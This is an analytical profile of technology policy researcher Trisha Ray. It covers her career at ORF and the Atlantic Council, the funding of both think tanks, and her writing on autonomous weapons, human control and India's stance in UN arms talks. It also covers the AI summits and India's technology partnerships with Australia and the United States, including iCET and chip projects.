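# Trisha Ray on AI Geopolitics, Military AI and India's Part in AI Governance

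## Trisha Ray's career and the background to the work

Trisha Ray is a technology policy researcher who writes about the international politics of artificial intelligence (AI), including which countries build and buy it, who writes the rules, and how armed forces use it. She is an associate director and resident fellow at the GeoTech Center of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. Before that she worked at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) in New Delhi. She writes about India most often, usually as an example of a country that has influence in AI without the resources of the United States or China.

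### From Delhi to Washington

Ray has a BA in journalism from Lady Shri Ram College, Delhi University, and an MA in security studies from Georgetown University in Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's profile *Trisha Ray*. In 2018 she was a program assistant at the Asia Society Policy Institute, also in Washington, where she wrote on AI policy in Asia and on security relations between India and the United States. In *Slow and Steady*, an article published that year in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, she described India as a late entrant to AI with a good deal of talent. She noted that the country had produced 643 widely cited AI papers in 2015, behind only the United States and China, but that until recently its AI research had taken place mainly in universities. She was still writing about the gap between India's talent and its institutions in 2026.

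By December 2018 Ray was a junior fellow in ORF's Cyber Initiative, according to the author's note in *Beyond the 'Lethal' in Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2018), her first long paper there on military AI. She next became an associate fellow at ORF's Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology. Forum 2000's page *Trisha Ray* lists her projects at that stage as the geopolitics of emerging technologies, AI governance and norms, and 5G mobile networks. Her last post at ORF was deputy director and fellow of the same centre, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Trisha Ray*. She also chaired CyFy, ORF's main technology conference, and joined a UNESCO working group on access to information.

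Ray had joined the Atlantic Council by August 2023, when it published her article on India's "right to repair" rules for electronics, which she signed as a resident fellow of the GeoTech Center. The date comes from *Trisha Ray*, a list of articles on the site of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). It is consistent with the text, in which Ray wrote about the G20 summit that New Delhi hosted that September as a future event. By November 2023 she was an associate director.

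### Two think tanks and their funders

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) was founded in 1990. *Parent Entity* (2020), an article in the Indian long-form magazine The Caravan, reports that Dhirubhai Ambani, the founder of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, oversaw its beginnings and that Reliance has remained by far its largest donor. ORF's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) states that its purpose is to support policymaking for a strong and prosperous India and to carry Indian views abroad to decision-makers in government, business, universities and civil society. It published more than 2,000 short articles and 200 long papers that year. ORF also runs the Raisina Dialogue with India's foreign ministry, an annual conference on world affairs that drew over 3,600 participants from 120 countries in 2024.

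The Observer Research Foundation's quarterly lists of domestic donations support The Caravan's account. In the twelve months to March 2022, when Ray was on the staff, Reliance gave 145 million of about 168 million rupees, or 86 percent. Its share had fallen to about 61 percent by the twelve months to March 2025, largely because the Indian arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco had become a major donor. American foundations also give money. The Hewlett Foundation funded the unit that Ray joined in 2018, with grants that included $150,000 over two years from August 2020, according to its *Observer Research Foundation* (2020).

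The Caravan criticised ORF for its closeness to the state as well as to Reliance. Its reporter described ORF as "increasingly an overt agent in Indian diplomacy", subsidised by a company with every reason to please the government. ORF maintains that it is independent. It is hard to say how far this affects Ray's own work. Reliance provides core funding, which supports the institution rather than a particular paper. Lockheed Martin's Indian subsidiary gave about 4.9 million rupees of project funding in the same quarter in which ORF published Ray's paper on autonomous weapons, but the funding lists do not identify the projects, so they do not link the money to the paper. Working at ORF does help explain Ray's perspective, because its researchers write for people who want to know what India should do and who expect India to have a say.

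The Atlantic Council starts from a different national interest. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* sums up its outlook as "The United States is stronger with allies and partners." The GeoTech Center, one of its five technology programmes, addresses American and foreign technologists and policymakers. The center also runs AI Connect, a training programme that, according to the Atlantic Council, took in 300 policymakers from over 70 "global majority" countries in its first two rounds. Ray has thus kept an audience in the developing world while gaining one in Washington. Some of her recent recommendations are for the American government, including those in an April 2026 commentary on what the Trump administration's AI supply-chain coalition, Pax Silica, needs to succeed.

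The Atlantic Council's donors are more varied than ORF's. According to its *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026), those who gave a million dollars or more in 2025 included the US Departments of State and Defense, the Rockefeller Foundation and the Embassy of the United Arab Emirates. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia gave smaller sums.

Two of Ray's 2026 publications have closer ties to sponsors. Google paid for *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), which assesses the United Arab Emirates, and the Emirati embassy supports the GeoTech Center's other work. The report's acknowledgments disclose both facts. The Embassy of India in Washington supported Ray's *India's AI playbook* (2026), which calls India "an instructive model" for developing AI talent. Both publications also contain criticism. The first criticises the UAE's AI ethics charter for having no means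 of enforcement, and the second names the loss of skilled people to richer countries as a serious weakness. These criticisms are probably safer to rely on than the favourable verdicts, which need more checking than they would from an author without financial ties to the governments' embassies.

### What Ray writes, and on what evidence

Ray's longest texts are research papers that think tanks call occasional papers or issue briefs. They usually survey a policy problem and end with recommendations. She has also written them for other institutions, including *The Encryption Debate in India*, a 2021 update on the country's encryption policy for the Carnegie Endowment. She has written columns for newspapers and magazines, including the Hindustan Times, the Indian Express and The Wire, and since 2023 many short commentaries for the Atlantic Council's website, often timed to a summit or a new government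 policy.

Group articles make it harder to say what Ray herself thinks. In some, a dozen or so colleagues each contribute a few signed paragraphs on the week's news. In others, the authors sign jointly. *The sovereignty trap*, a July 2024 article on the hazards of invoking sovereignty in digital policy, has five authors according to DFRLab's list, and its argument belongs to all of them.

Ray relies mostly on public evidence. For the 2018 weapons paper she drew on a UN report, Indian government figures, press reports, and remarks by defence analysts and people in the AI industry. *India's AI playbook* grew out of a panel discussion that the Atlantic Council held on January 23, 2026. Readers can check these sources, and they suit Ray's questions, which are mainly about what governments have announced and what they should do next. They give weaker support to claims about effects. Official documents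 and expert opinion can make it plausible that a border surveillance system reduces casualties, or that a training scheme keeps engineers at home, but they cannot settle either question.

The UAE report is the most systematic of these works. Ray and colleagues divide a country's readiness for AI into five "pillars": strategic vision, governance capacity, human capital, innovation ecosystem and industrial capacity. They score three metrics for each pillar from 1 (very limited) to 5 (leading), average them to get the pillar's score, and add the five pillar scores for a total of up to 25. The UAE gets 17.5, which makes it an "advanced" AI power (16 to 20). The scores are based on international rankings, policy documents and an interview that supplied, for instance, the UAE AI Office's count of more than fifty chief AI officers in government bodies across the country.

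The same scale is meant to be used for other countries, and a fixed scale makes comparison easier. But turning a mixture of rankings and documents into a 3 or a 4 takes judgment. Equal weights are also a choice, and a different weighting could change the total considerably. The international rankings diverge widely too. Stanford University ranks the UAE fifth in the world for AI overall, but twenty-second of twenty-four for the concentration of AI talent.

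### From weapons to "sovereign AI"

Ray's first large subject was autonomous weapons, which can detect, select and engage targets without human intervention. United Nations documents call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. People can keep control over them in two main ways. With a human in the loop, a person must authorise each use of force. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervisor stops it, which speeds up the response but leaves the supervisor less time to think.

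International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons. It requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep force proportionate. It holds states, and to some extent individuals, responsible, but as Ray pointed out in 2018, it has no provision for doing the same to a machine. It is therefore important to decide which person is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

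Governments discuss these questions in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which they set up in 2016 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) after three years of informal meetings. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block a text. This matters when states are as divided as they were in 2018. By then, 26 countries had called for a ban, while four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had rejected one.

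Most writing on the subject at the time dealt with the great powers. Ray focused on middle powers, states with real regional weight but without great-power resources, and took India, South Korea, Indonesia and the Philippines as examples. She kept this focus after she moved on from weapons. At the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), she widened her subject to the partnerships through which such countries get technology they cannot easily develop alone. ORF's list of her publications includes a paper on critical technologies in India-Australia relations, which she wrote with four co-authors, and her write-up of a dialogue on cybersecurity between India and the Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN. The most important frameworks in this part of her work are the Quad, the diplomatic grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, and iCET, a US-India technology initiative that the two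 governments announced in May 2022.

The same list includes a paper on AI inequity and climate change, which introduces a larger political grouping, the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific). This group only partly overlaps with the middle powers. South Korea, for example, is a rich middle power outside the Global South, while Rwanda is a Global South country with few of a middle power's means. India is in both groups, which is one reason Ray can use it as an example in quite different kinds of argument.

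After moving to Washington, Ray at first worked on a wide range of subjects, from electronic waste to copyright in AI-generated work. Since late 2025 she has concentrated on AI adoption, meaning the spread of AI into everyday use in firms and public services, and on the conditions for doing that safely. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada describes her current focus as scaling AI safely and responsibly across jurisdictions, together with trends in "sovereign AI", states' efforts to have AI models, data and computing power under their own control. According to DFRLab's list, her latest commentaries, from October and November 2026, discuss industry self-regulation and the risk that AI agents will weaken human judgment, and neither is mainly about India.

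### The AI summits

Much of the recent work responds to a series of international summits on AI. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Officials from twenty-seven countries attended, along with company representatives and researchers. China, the European Union and the United States all signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, which stressed international cooperation and the responsibilities of companies that build the most advanced models. Britain also announced an AI Safety Institute to study those models' capabilities and risks. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Turkey took part, but Ray and the British computer scientist Wendy Hall observed in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) that the guest list beyond the government delegations was weighted heavily towards Europe and the United States.

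South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The first summit had "safety" in its name, but the Paris meeting was called the AI Action Summit and the New Delhi meeting the AI Impact Summit.

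## Military AI and autonomous weapons

In her December 2018 paper, Ray argued that autonomous weapons could benefit middle powers, provided that people remain answerable for what the weapons do. South Korea has a shrinking pool of soldiers, Indonesia has thousands of islands to watch, and India faces conflicts in mountains, in cities and off its coast. In later pieces she grew warier of military AI and tried to explain why India commits itself to so little in UN discussions of it.

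### Borders, cities and the sea

Ray began with the borders of Asia, which has 34 percent of the world's militarised territorial disputes. South Korea expects its population to fall by a quarter by 2060, and about 1.1 million mines make its border with North Korea dangerous to patrol. India has enough people, but the 250,000 members of its Border Security Force work in harsh conditions. Patrol robots and fixed sensors could watch these borders and alert soldiers. India had already started a pilot system combining thermal cameras, radar and balloon-borne sensors, but it faced delays, poor infrastructure and a lack of technicians.

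Ray gives two different periods for the same figures on the strain on the border force. Her 2018 paper reports 529 suicides and 491 deaths in action from 2012 to 2018, while her essay *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons* (2020) gives the same numbers for 2001 to 2016. The longer period is more likely, because the headline of the news report she cited in 2018 gives 700 suicides in six years for all of India's central armed police forces. Suicides outnumber deaths in action in either case, but the longer period means about 33 suicides a year instead of 88.

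Ray's urban examples were Kashmir, where civilian deaths rose from 15 in 2016 to 40 in 2017, and Marawi in the Philippines, where a battle with fighters linked to Islamic State displaced 98 percent of the population. She imagined an operation in which surveillance drones first map the area and tag hospitals and schools for protection, and a commander adjusts the plan. Troops then enter under a swarm of armed drones that shields them from attack, while other machines bring supplies and evacuate the wounded.

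Ray thought a fully autonomous system in a city was still unrealistic because machine learning was not reliable enough. Her evidence about the components of such a system came largely from laboratories. Researchers at Sony, for example, had trained an image-recognition model to 75 percent accuracy in about four minutes. The training was fast, but a model that mislabels a quarter of its test images is far from being able to distinguish a fighter from a bystander.

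At sea, forces cannot be everywhere at once. India's harbour defence system at Visakhapatnam and Mumbai uses radar, cameras and sonar to track threats, but it cannot act on them. Ray proposed a version that would send armed drones to inspect a vessel, warn it, fire warning shots and, as a last resort, destroy it. She also recommended unmanned minesweepers. The paper states that India has two working minesweepers in one passage and none in another. The press headlines in her notes support the second figure, but India clearly needs mine clearance in either case.

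Most of these machines would be used for surveillance, mapping, transport or mine clearance. Few would choose a target and fire at it, which is Ray's own definition of an autonomous weapon. She therefore makes a much better case for autonomy in armed forces than for autonomous weapons.

### Who decides to fire

Ray's main example of human control is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that South Korea deployed along its border with the North. The gun can issue a spoken warning and recognise signs of surrender, such as raised arms or a dropped weapon. In its supervised mode, it then alerts an operator, who decides whether to shoot. It also has a mode that needs no authorisation, but after criticism South Korea committed to keeping a human in the loop permanently. One operator can control several guns, so the army still needs fewer soldiers.

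Ray compared the South Korean arrangement with a system that has a human on the loop and fires without waiting for permission. Its speed might deter attackers during an incursion by punishing them immediately. The South Korean arrangement saves labour. The faster system saves time by removing the pause in which someone could notice that the intruder is a lost farmer. Ray called such a system "fraught with ethical issues" but did not rule it out.

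The UN expert group had agreed in 2018 that human accountability cannot pass to machines. Ray argued that this principle usually helps an army do its job. In Kashmir the civilians at risk are often Indian citizens, and counter-insurgency depends on their cooperation, so commanders who must answer for wrongful deaths have both a military and a moral reason to prevent them. At sea, somebody has to weigh the diplomatic consequences of firing on a foreign vessel, and Ray did not think anyone could build that judgment into a machine.

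She admitted that the principle is hard to apply in cities. Requiring an operator to authorise every action in a crowded, hostile street could slow the system so much that soldiers and civilians died during the delay. As a compromise, she would let skilled operators supervise the system instead of deciding each case. This has a serious drawback, because a commander can be legally responsible for a strike that nobody had time to judge, and punishment afterwards does not help anyone the strike killed.

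Even when a human in the loop must approve a strike beforehand, that approval can add very little oversight. CENJOWS's *AI in Warfare*, an article from an Indian military think tank, recounts the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. Officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it proposes targets and does not fire.

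Ray's other qualification, in her conclusion, is that the argument assumes a democracy that wants to avoid unnecessary deaths because it is transparent enough for voters and courts to hold it to account for them. This is a demanding condition even for India. A footnote to Ray's 2020 essay gives two counts of civilian deaths in Kashmir in 2018: 37 from the home ministry and 160 from a coalition of local civil society groups. When the counts differ this much, it is hard to hold anyone responsible for the difference.

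### What Ray wanted India to build

Ray first recommended that the armed forces work with universities so that AI students could also learn how military operations work. A 2017 index ranked India 92nd of 118 countries for its ability to attract talent.

She also proposed that the army, navy and air force each set up a Futures Command, modelled on one the US Army created in 2018. Sujeet Samaddar, a retired naval officer, had told her that the services specify what should go into a weapon when they ought to specify what it should achieve. They also buy in small batches to meet immediate needs, which gives Indian manufacturers no reason to build up capacity. The new commands would describe a problem, invite private firms to demonstrate prototypes and have soldiers test them on the spot.

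Each command would contain a committee on human accountability. It would set rules for lethal force outside armed conflict, for instance on naval patrol, and would require a failure modes and effects analysis of every AI system the military buys. Engineers use this method to list the ways a product can fail and to limit the damage. For AI, the list would include both internal faults and outside attacks, such as images designed to fool the software. India has not signed the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, one of which requires states to review the legality of new weapons, so the committees would provide a domestic check that India has not accepted by treaty. But because the committees would sit inside the body that acquires weapons, they will find it harder to reject one than an independent reviewer would.

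India has since addressed some of Ray's concerns. In October 2024 it unveiled guidelines for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, published by the New Delhi defence think tank MP-IDSA, describes them as a risk-based assessment model. The government's *UNSG Submission*, sent to the UN in 2025, lists the framework's five principles as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. These cover much of what Ray wanted from failure analysis, but they omit accountability, her central concern. Elsewhere, the submission does call human judgment and oversight "essential".

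### Escalation and deniable attacks

Ray concluded that autonomous systems were "a plausible tool for preventing and de-escalating border conflicts". Yet in the same discussion she suggested that armed autonomous units, guided by a surveillance network, could eliminate Pakistan's tactical nuclear weapons before Pakistan used them. This tension is a more serious problem for her border argument than its figures are.

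Pakistan developed these short-range weapons to counter Cold Start, an Indian plan for quick conventional attacks across the border. If its generals believed that Indian machines could find and destroy the weapons in the first hours of a war, they would have reason to disperse them, let junior officers fire them, or use them early. Each of these steps would make nuclear war more likely. A border system that only watches may well calm a crisis because it reduces surprise, but one that threatens a nuclear arsenal makes a crisis more dangerous. Ray did not discuss this difference.

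Ray did see the danger of autonomous weapons in an adversary's hands. In *Machine-driven weapons need an international system of accountability*, a column for the Indian Express, Ray (2019) recalled the unmarked Russian soldiers who appeared in Crimea in 2014 and whom Moscow at first disowned. Autonomous weapons could make such denials easier. A state could use them directly, give them to insurgents, or lose them to thieves, and in the first two cases it could claim that the weapons had been stolen or had gone rogue. Ray named Pakistan as a country that might do this. The 2018 paper mostly treats accountability as a matter of who within an army answers for a death. The column extends this to identifying which state launched an attack, which a human operator in the loop doesn't make possible if nobody can tell whom the operator works for.

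She proposed an export control group, which technology companies would set up with governments' support. Suppliers would have to prove that they had safeguards against theft and hacking, and industry would write the standards. MP-IDSA points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement to which India belongs, already covers many components of autonomous weapons, including drones, sensors and navigation equipment, though not the weapons as a class. Export controls are harder to apply to software with ordinary civilian uses. They are also hard to reconcile with India's long-standing complaint that such rules keep technology from countries that do not yet have it.

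In a later interview with Analytics India Magazine, *In Conversation With Trisha Ray*, Ray treated the problem as mutual between India and Pakistan. Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, in 2013, but she thought it unlikely to keep to that position if India deployed them.

### India's defence AI and the case against "catching up"

India began to organise its military AI in 2018, the year of Ray's paper, when the defence ministry set up a task force. The ministry never published the task force's report, but in 2019 it announced a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Project Agency. It also runs competitions for start-ups. In an article for the Observer Research Foundation, written after the first international summit on military AI in February 2023, Ray reported that 40 of the 70 AI projects planned for state-owned defence companies were complete by 2022. According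 to CENJOWS, the government has also published a list of 75 priority areas, including cyber security, drones and data processing. However, a completed project may go unused, which is roughly the complaint Ray had heard about defence procurement in 2018.

The article is much more sceptical than her first paper. Ray warned against "tech solutionism", the habit of buying technology to solve problems that are not technical. In 2018 she had called border drones a way to help overstretched soldiers, but now she asked whether they ease a border conflict or raise the risk of accidental escalation. She also asked whether unmanned systems help or harm peacebuilding in internal conflicts. These are the right questions to ask about her earlier examples. If border guards are killing themselves, for instance, shorter postings or better housing might help more than a sensor network.

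She also criticised Indian policy papers that justify military AI as "catching up" with China. She argued that this makes ethics an afterthought, because India then bases its needs on what China buys. MP-IDSA disagrees, arguing that China is working to make its forces more autonomous and that India "cannot afford to lag". MP-IDSA is partly right, since a country has to consider its neighbour's weapons when choosing its own. But Ray's point about method also holds, because an Indian commander who knows what China has bought still may not know which of it would work in the Himalayas.

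### "Ambivalent by design"

In the 2020 essay, Ray described India's stance on autonomous weapons as "ambivalent by design". She sorted governments into three camps. "Absolutists" want a complete ban, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 30 such countries in October 2019. "Laissez faireists", twelve states including the United States, Russia, Israel and Britain, oppose a treaty. "Regulators" accept the weapons within limits, and many want a new instrument that requires meaningful human control.

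Ray placed India among the regulators and wrote that it prefers light regulation. The camps are not clearly separated. Her essay describes Chile both as an absolutist and as a co-author of a regulators' proposal, and MP-IDSA puts the United States and Britain in the same group as India. The talks take place under the CCW, as Ray's 2018 paper stated, though she wrote elsewhere that they belong to the UN Conference on Disarmament.

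She gave three reasons for India's ambivalence. India wants to keep weapons that could help on its borders and at sea, it wants to protect a young AI industry from rules that would "stigmatize" technologies with civilian uses, and as a democracy it has to answer to its citizens. Ray's evidence for the third reason is the weakest. She cites a passage in a 2014 Indian statement about not making war easier, and a 2019 online poll in which 37 percent of Indian respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 50 percent supported them. Her essay also records more than 350 internet shutdowns in India between 2014 and 2019 and the use of facial recognition against protesters, neither of which suggests a government much constrained by its citizens' concerns.

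The design is easiest to see in the definition that India offered in March 2019. An autonomous weapon, on this account, has five characteristics:

- It functions independently after launch or activation, until the final phase.
- It navigates, tracks targets and adapts to changes around it.
- It can tell friendly from opposing forces.
- It takes decisions of its own, beyond actions programmed in advance.
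- It learns, and can therefore work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

The advocacy group Human Rights Watch asks only whether a system selects and engages targets. A sentry gun that fired without permission would meet that test, but if it followed fixed instructions and never learned, it would fall outside India's definition, assuming that a weapon must have all five characteristics. Ray noted that India had thus moved close to Britain, whose definition describes machines that exist only in science fiction. A government can support strict rules for such weapons while giving up almost nothing. *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS*, from the Takshashila Institution, another Indian think tank, makes the same criticism of high thresholds in general, that whatever falls below them looks acceptable. It recommends that India treat human control as a condition for using these weapons and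 eventually support a binding treaty.

### India's votes since 2023

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first resolution passed by 164 votes to 5. India voted against it, along with Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). India abstained in 2024, when 161 states voted in favour according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. In 2025 India voted in favour.

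India's own explanations suggest that its vote changed when the text came closer to what it had wanted all along, rather than through a steady conversion. In *India's Explanation of Vote* (2024), the Permanent Mission of India to the UN objected to "parallel mandates and processes" outside the CCW. The mission's *Explanation of Vote* (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the proper forum. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW to complete its work with a view to future negotiations.

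India's 2025 submission to the UN is also consistent with Ray's account. In it, India asks governments to regulate the uses of military AI rather than the technology itself, warns against stigmatizing the technology, and insists on access to it for development. Indian diplomats were already taking these positions before 2020. Ray's term "regulator" fits India less well, because many of Ray's regulators want new binding law, which India considers premature. No country with a settled wish to regulate would have joined Russia and Belarus in 2023.

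India voted for separate resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, but the mission's *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025) records a further reservation, that India accepts no obligations from human rights law in armed conflict. This bears on Ray's urban example because, in Kashmir, it would leave accountability more to India's own laws, which Ray had said would need new provisions to prevent misuse.

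### Voluntary norms and the Geneva decision

India seems to object to more than binding law, because it has also stayed out of the voluntary texts produced by the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). CENJOWS reports that India endorsed neither the Call to Action from The Hague in 2023 nor the Blueprint for Action from Seoul in 2024, which 61 countries supported. CENJOWS calls this approach "wait and watch" and considers it a mistake. India complains that others wrote the nuclear rules without it, and by staying out it risks the same result with military AI.

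Ray doubted the summits for a different reason. In her Observer Research Foundation article, she found few new rules in the Call to Action or in the declaration on military AI that the United States launched the same year. Both call for AI literacy in armed forces, auditable systems, and safety mechanisms. But she said they could be starting points if governments moved "beyond signalling".

MP-IDSA defends voluntary norms, arguing that states have not agreed on what autonomy means, that the technology is still changing, and that a treaty the main military powers refuse to join would restrain only countries that pose little danger. The American declaration has 58 signatories and asks them to test systems rigorously and have senior officials approve the most consequential ones, which is more than a stalled treaty delivers. These are fair reasons to start with voluntary rules but weaker reasons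 to stop there, because breaking a voluntary promise in wartime violates no law. MP-IDSA's position also makes India's refusals harder to explain, since it wants India to promote a voluntary declaration through the UN.

The most likely explanation is that India cares most about the forum. The CCW's consensus rule gives India a veto. Ray called the result of that rule a "tyranny of the minority", with Russia and the United States in mind. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI notes, however, that the CCW is one of the few places where the major powers still discuss arms control, and that rules without them would achieve little.

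On September 5, 2026, the CCW's 128 member states finally agreed by consensus on a text that defines autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, still named India, with the United States, Russia and Israel, among the "key opponents of negotiations". On November 21 the members agreed to develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted these rules to be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel left that question open, and that Russia's procedural objections had already forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

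This outcome is close to ideal for India. The talks stay in the CCW, consensus still applies, and nobody has yet had to choose between a treaty and a declaration. That choice will be hard to put off beyond 2028, but even a treaty would not have to bind India. As Ray explained in the Analytics India Magazine interview, CCW members do not have to join every protocol, so India could help write the rules on autonomous weapons and then decline to ratify them.

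## India's technology partnerships, China and chips

India joins many technology partnerships but keeps its commitments loose, much as it does in arms talks. Ray explains this as an effort to depend less on China without depending too heavily on the United States. Her confidence in Washington was low in early 2021 and high in 2024, and has since fallen.

### Australia and the "Digital Quad"

Ray (2021) summarised her joint paper on India and Australia in *Critical technologies and the Indo-Pacific*, an essay for the Azure Forum, an Irish security think tank. She wrote that the two countries were moving closer because both were suspicious of China and needed reliable partners while a volatile United States turned inward. She used the term "Digital Quad" to describe a change in the Quad, which had started as a counterweight to China at sea and which its members were now using to cooperate on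 cybersecurity, critical networks and research.

To make their 5G networks more secure, Australia had openly banned Chinese suppliers and India had informally kept them out. Australian operators complained that the ban left them with only Ericsson and Nokia, but Ray thought the networks' long-term security outweighed this drawback. She cited a plan by India's Jio Platforms to develop "indigenous" 5G equipment as an example of an alternative. Jio's partner was the American company Qualcomm, so the plan would have reduced India's dependence on foreign technology less than "indigenous" suggests.

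Rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts, were harder to secure. Australia is the second-largest exporter, and together with India it holds nearly eight percent of the world's reserves. But both countries relied on China to supply their electronics industries, because reserves are of little use to manufacturers until they are refined. India and Australia had signed a memorandum on critical minerals in June 2020, but it only committed them to "explore opportunities".

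Ray did not think supply chains and fear of China could hold the partnership together for long. She wanted scholarships for Indian researchers in Australia, and trust based on shared values. She warned that the world, "India included", was taking an illiberal turn that would put this trust at risk. She did not say which Indian policies she had in mind or how much Australia would tolerate. The warning has not come true so far, at least for the Quad, whose other members deepened their cooperation with India over the next few years. Ray's 2024 account of friction between India and the United States covers taxes, competition law and visas, but not democracy. Worry about China seems to have mattered more to India's partners than she expected.

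### Partners on every side

In September 2024, just after a Quad summit in Delaware, Ray tried to describe India's overall strategy in her article for The Diplomat, *India’s Technology Engagement Strategy*. She pointed out that Australia, Japan and the United States have published priorities for technology diplomacy but India has not, so she inferred India's priorities from what it does.

She began with jobs. A fifth of the world's people under 25 live in India, and unemployment was a major issue in the 2024 election. The government wants to expand manufacturing and training, and in 2020 it launched a $24 billion scheme that pays companies to manufacture in India. Officials said the scheme had paid out about $1.02 billion, roughly 4 percent of that total, to companies including the electronics makers Foxconn, Wistron and Pegatron.

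India looks for help with these aims in several groupings. It belongs to the Quad, to I2U2 (with Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States), and to BRICS, whose original members also include Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. India works with China in BRICS while working against Chinese influence in the Quad, an approach Ray called "deeply pragmatic". Each grouping offers India something different, and India's partners accept the arrangement because they want access to the Indian market and India's help in balancing China.

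The approach also lets India carry on when a grouping stalls. Ray wrote that I2U2 went dormant after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and the war in Gaza, but that India kept working with its members separately. For example, Israel's Tower Semiconductor and India's Adani Group announced plans for a $10 billion chip project. Ray dated I2U2's launch to September 2023, weeks before the attack. Sameer Patil and Vivek Mishra date its first leaders' summit to July 2022 in their chapter of *Aligned but Autonomous*, an Observer Research Foundation volume on India-US relations. The group therefore had longer to produce results than Ray's account implies.

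Almost any set of memberships could be called "pragmatic", so cases where India had to choose are more informative. India kept Chinese companies out of its 5G networks despite the cost, and Ray reported speculation that it was unenthusiastic about enlarging BRICS, partly because new members might upset its balance with China. India seems willing to join groups that include China as long as it does not have to rely on Chinese equipment.

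### How iCET came about

Ray was most hopeful about the United States in *India-U.S. Technology Ties* (2024), a brief first published as a chapter in the same Observer Research Foundation volume. She and four co-authors had written *India-U.S. Relations* (Carmack, Mathur and colleagues, 2022), which called the United States India's "most comprehensive strategic partner".

The 2024 brief opens with two contradictions. India's middle class is embracing new technology while the country still has to include its poorest tenth, and its government calls for self-sufficiency while offering Indian technology and talent to the world. Ray argued that the partnership with Washington had grown because of these contradictions. She left the connection largely implicit, but a country that wants its own chip industry and lacks the know-how has good reason to look for a partner that has it.

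Links between the Indian and American technology industries went back decades, and the millennium bug scare of the late 1990s helped Indian software companies win more ambitious projects and clients. In 2012 the two governments began an initiative to develop and produce defence technology together. Ray called its record "lacklustre" but thought it had cleared some bureaucratic hurdles. In 2018 the United States gave India its top tier of trade authorisation, which makes it easier to export sensitive goods to India. Ray wrote that only treaty allies had received this status before.

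China then gave both governments a reason to work together more closely. Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies had invested in Indian start-ups such as Paytm and Ola. In April 2020 India began requiring government approval for investment from any country with which it shares a land border, a rule that covers China without naming it. Ray also pointed to India's dependence on Chinese chips. By her figures, China supplied $4.25 billion (79 percent) of the $5.38 billion of semiconductors India imported in 2021. But those figures are for a trade category called "semiconductor devices", which includes solar cells and leaves out integrated circuits. Much of the money probably went on solar equipment, so the figures do not show how far India depends on China for processors and memory.

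Ray listed six areas of work for iCET, the initiative that President Biden and Prime Minister Modi then announced:

- research and standards in AI, quantum technology and high-performance computing
- joint development and production of defence equipment
- semiconductor plants, supply chains and training
- space
- university partnerships in science and engineering
- 5G, 6G and open telecom networks

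The two national security advisers ran the initiative, which Ray took as a sign of support from the top.

Ray expected disputes between India and the United States to continue. India regards the dominance of large technology companies, most of them American, as a threat to fair competition. A draft Indian bill from early 2024 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a company's global turnover. India also taxed foreign companies' online business, and American trade officials called the tax discriminatory because 72 percent of the companies liable were American. Indians, meanwhile, resent waiting decades for US green cards.

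The brief is about charting a course, but it makes few recommendations. Ray's clearest proposal is to let skilled people move in both directions, with each country recognising the other's qualifications. She noted that India was getting better at keeping its experts, with a fifth of Indian AI researchers staying to work there in 2022. She nevertheless predicted that the two countries would "only" grow closer over the next decade.

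### What iCET delivered

That month Carnegie India, another New Delhi think tank, published *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)* (Chaudhuri and Bhandari, 2024). The paper also concluded that iCET was delivering, but it examined individual projects and reported more doubt among the people involved. Some spoke of "iCET fatigue" because the governments had announced more than they had the capacity to carry out.

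The best-known project is a plant in Gujarat where the American company Micron will test and package memory chips. The plant will not fabricate chips, which is the most demanding step in making them. India agreed the company's tax treatment in under six months, while comparable deals take up to six years. Micron is paying $825 million of the $2.75 billion cost, and Indian public incentives cover the rest. If the plant creates the 5,000 direct jobs that the governments announced, India will have paid about $385,000 for each. The subsidy may be worthwhile if other companies follow, but it makes the plant weaker evidence of private confidence in India than the total investment suggests.

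Training is further behind. The equipment maker Lam Research promised to train 60,000 Indian engineers with software that simulates a chip factory. Chaudhuri and Bhandari expected about 2,800 students to take part in 2024. At that rate the programme would take more than 21 years, though they expected enrolment to rise.

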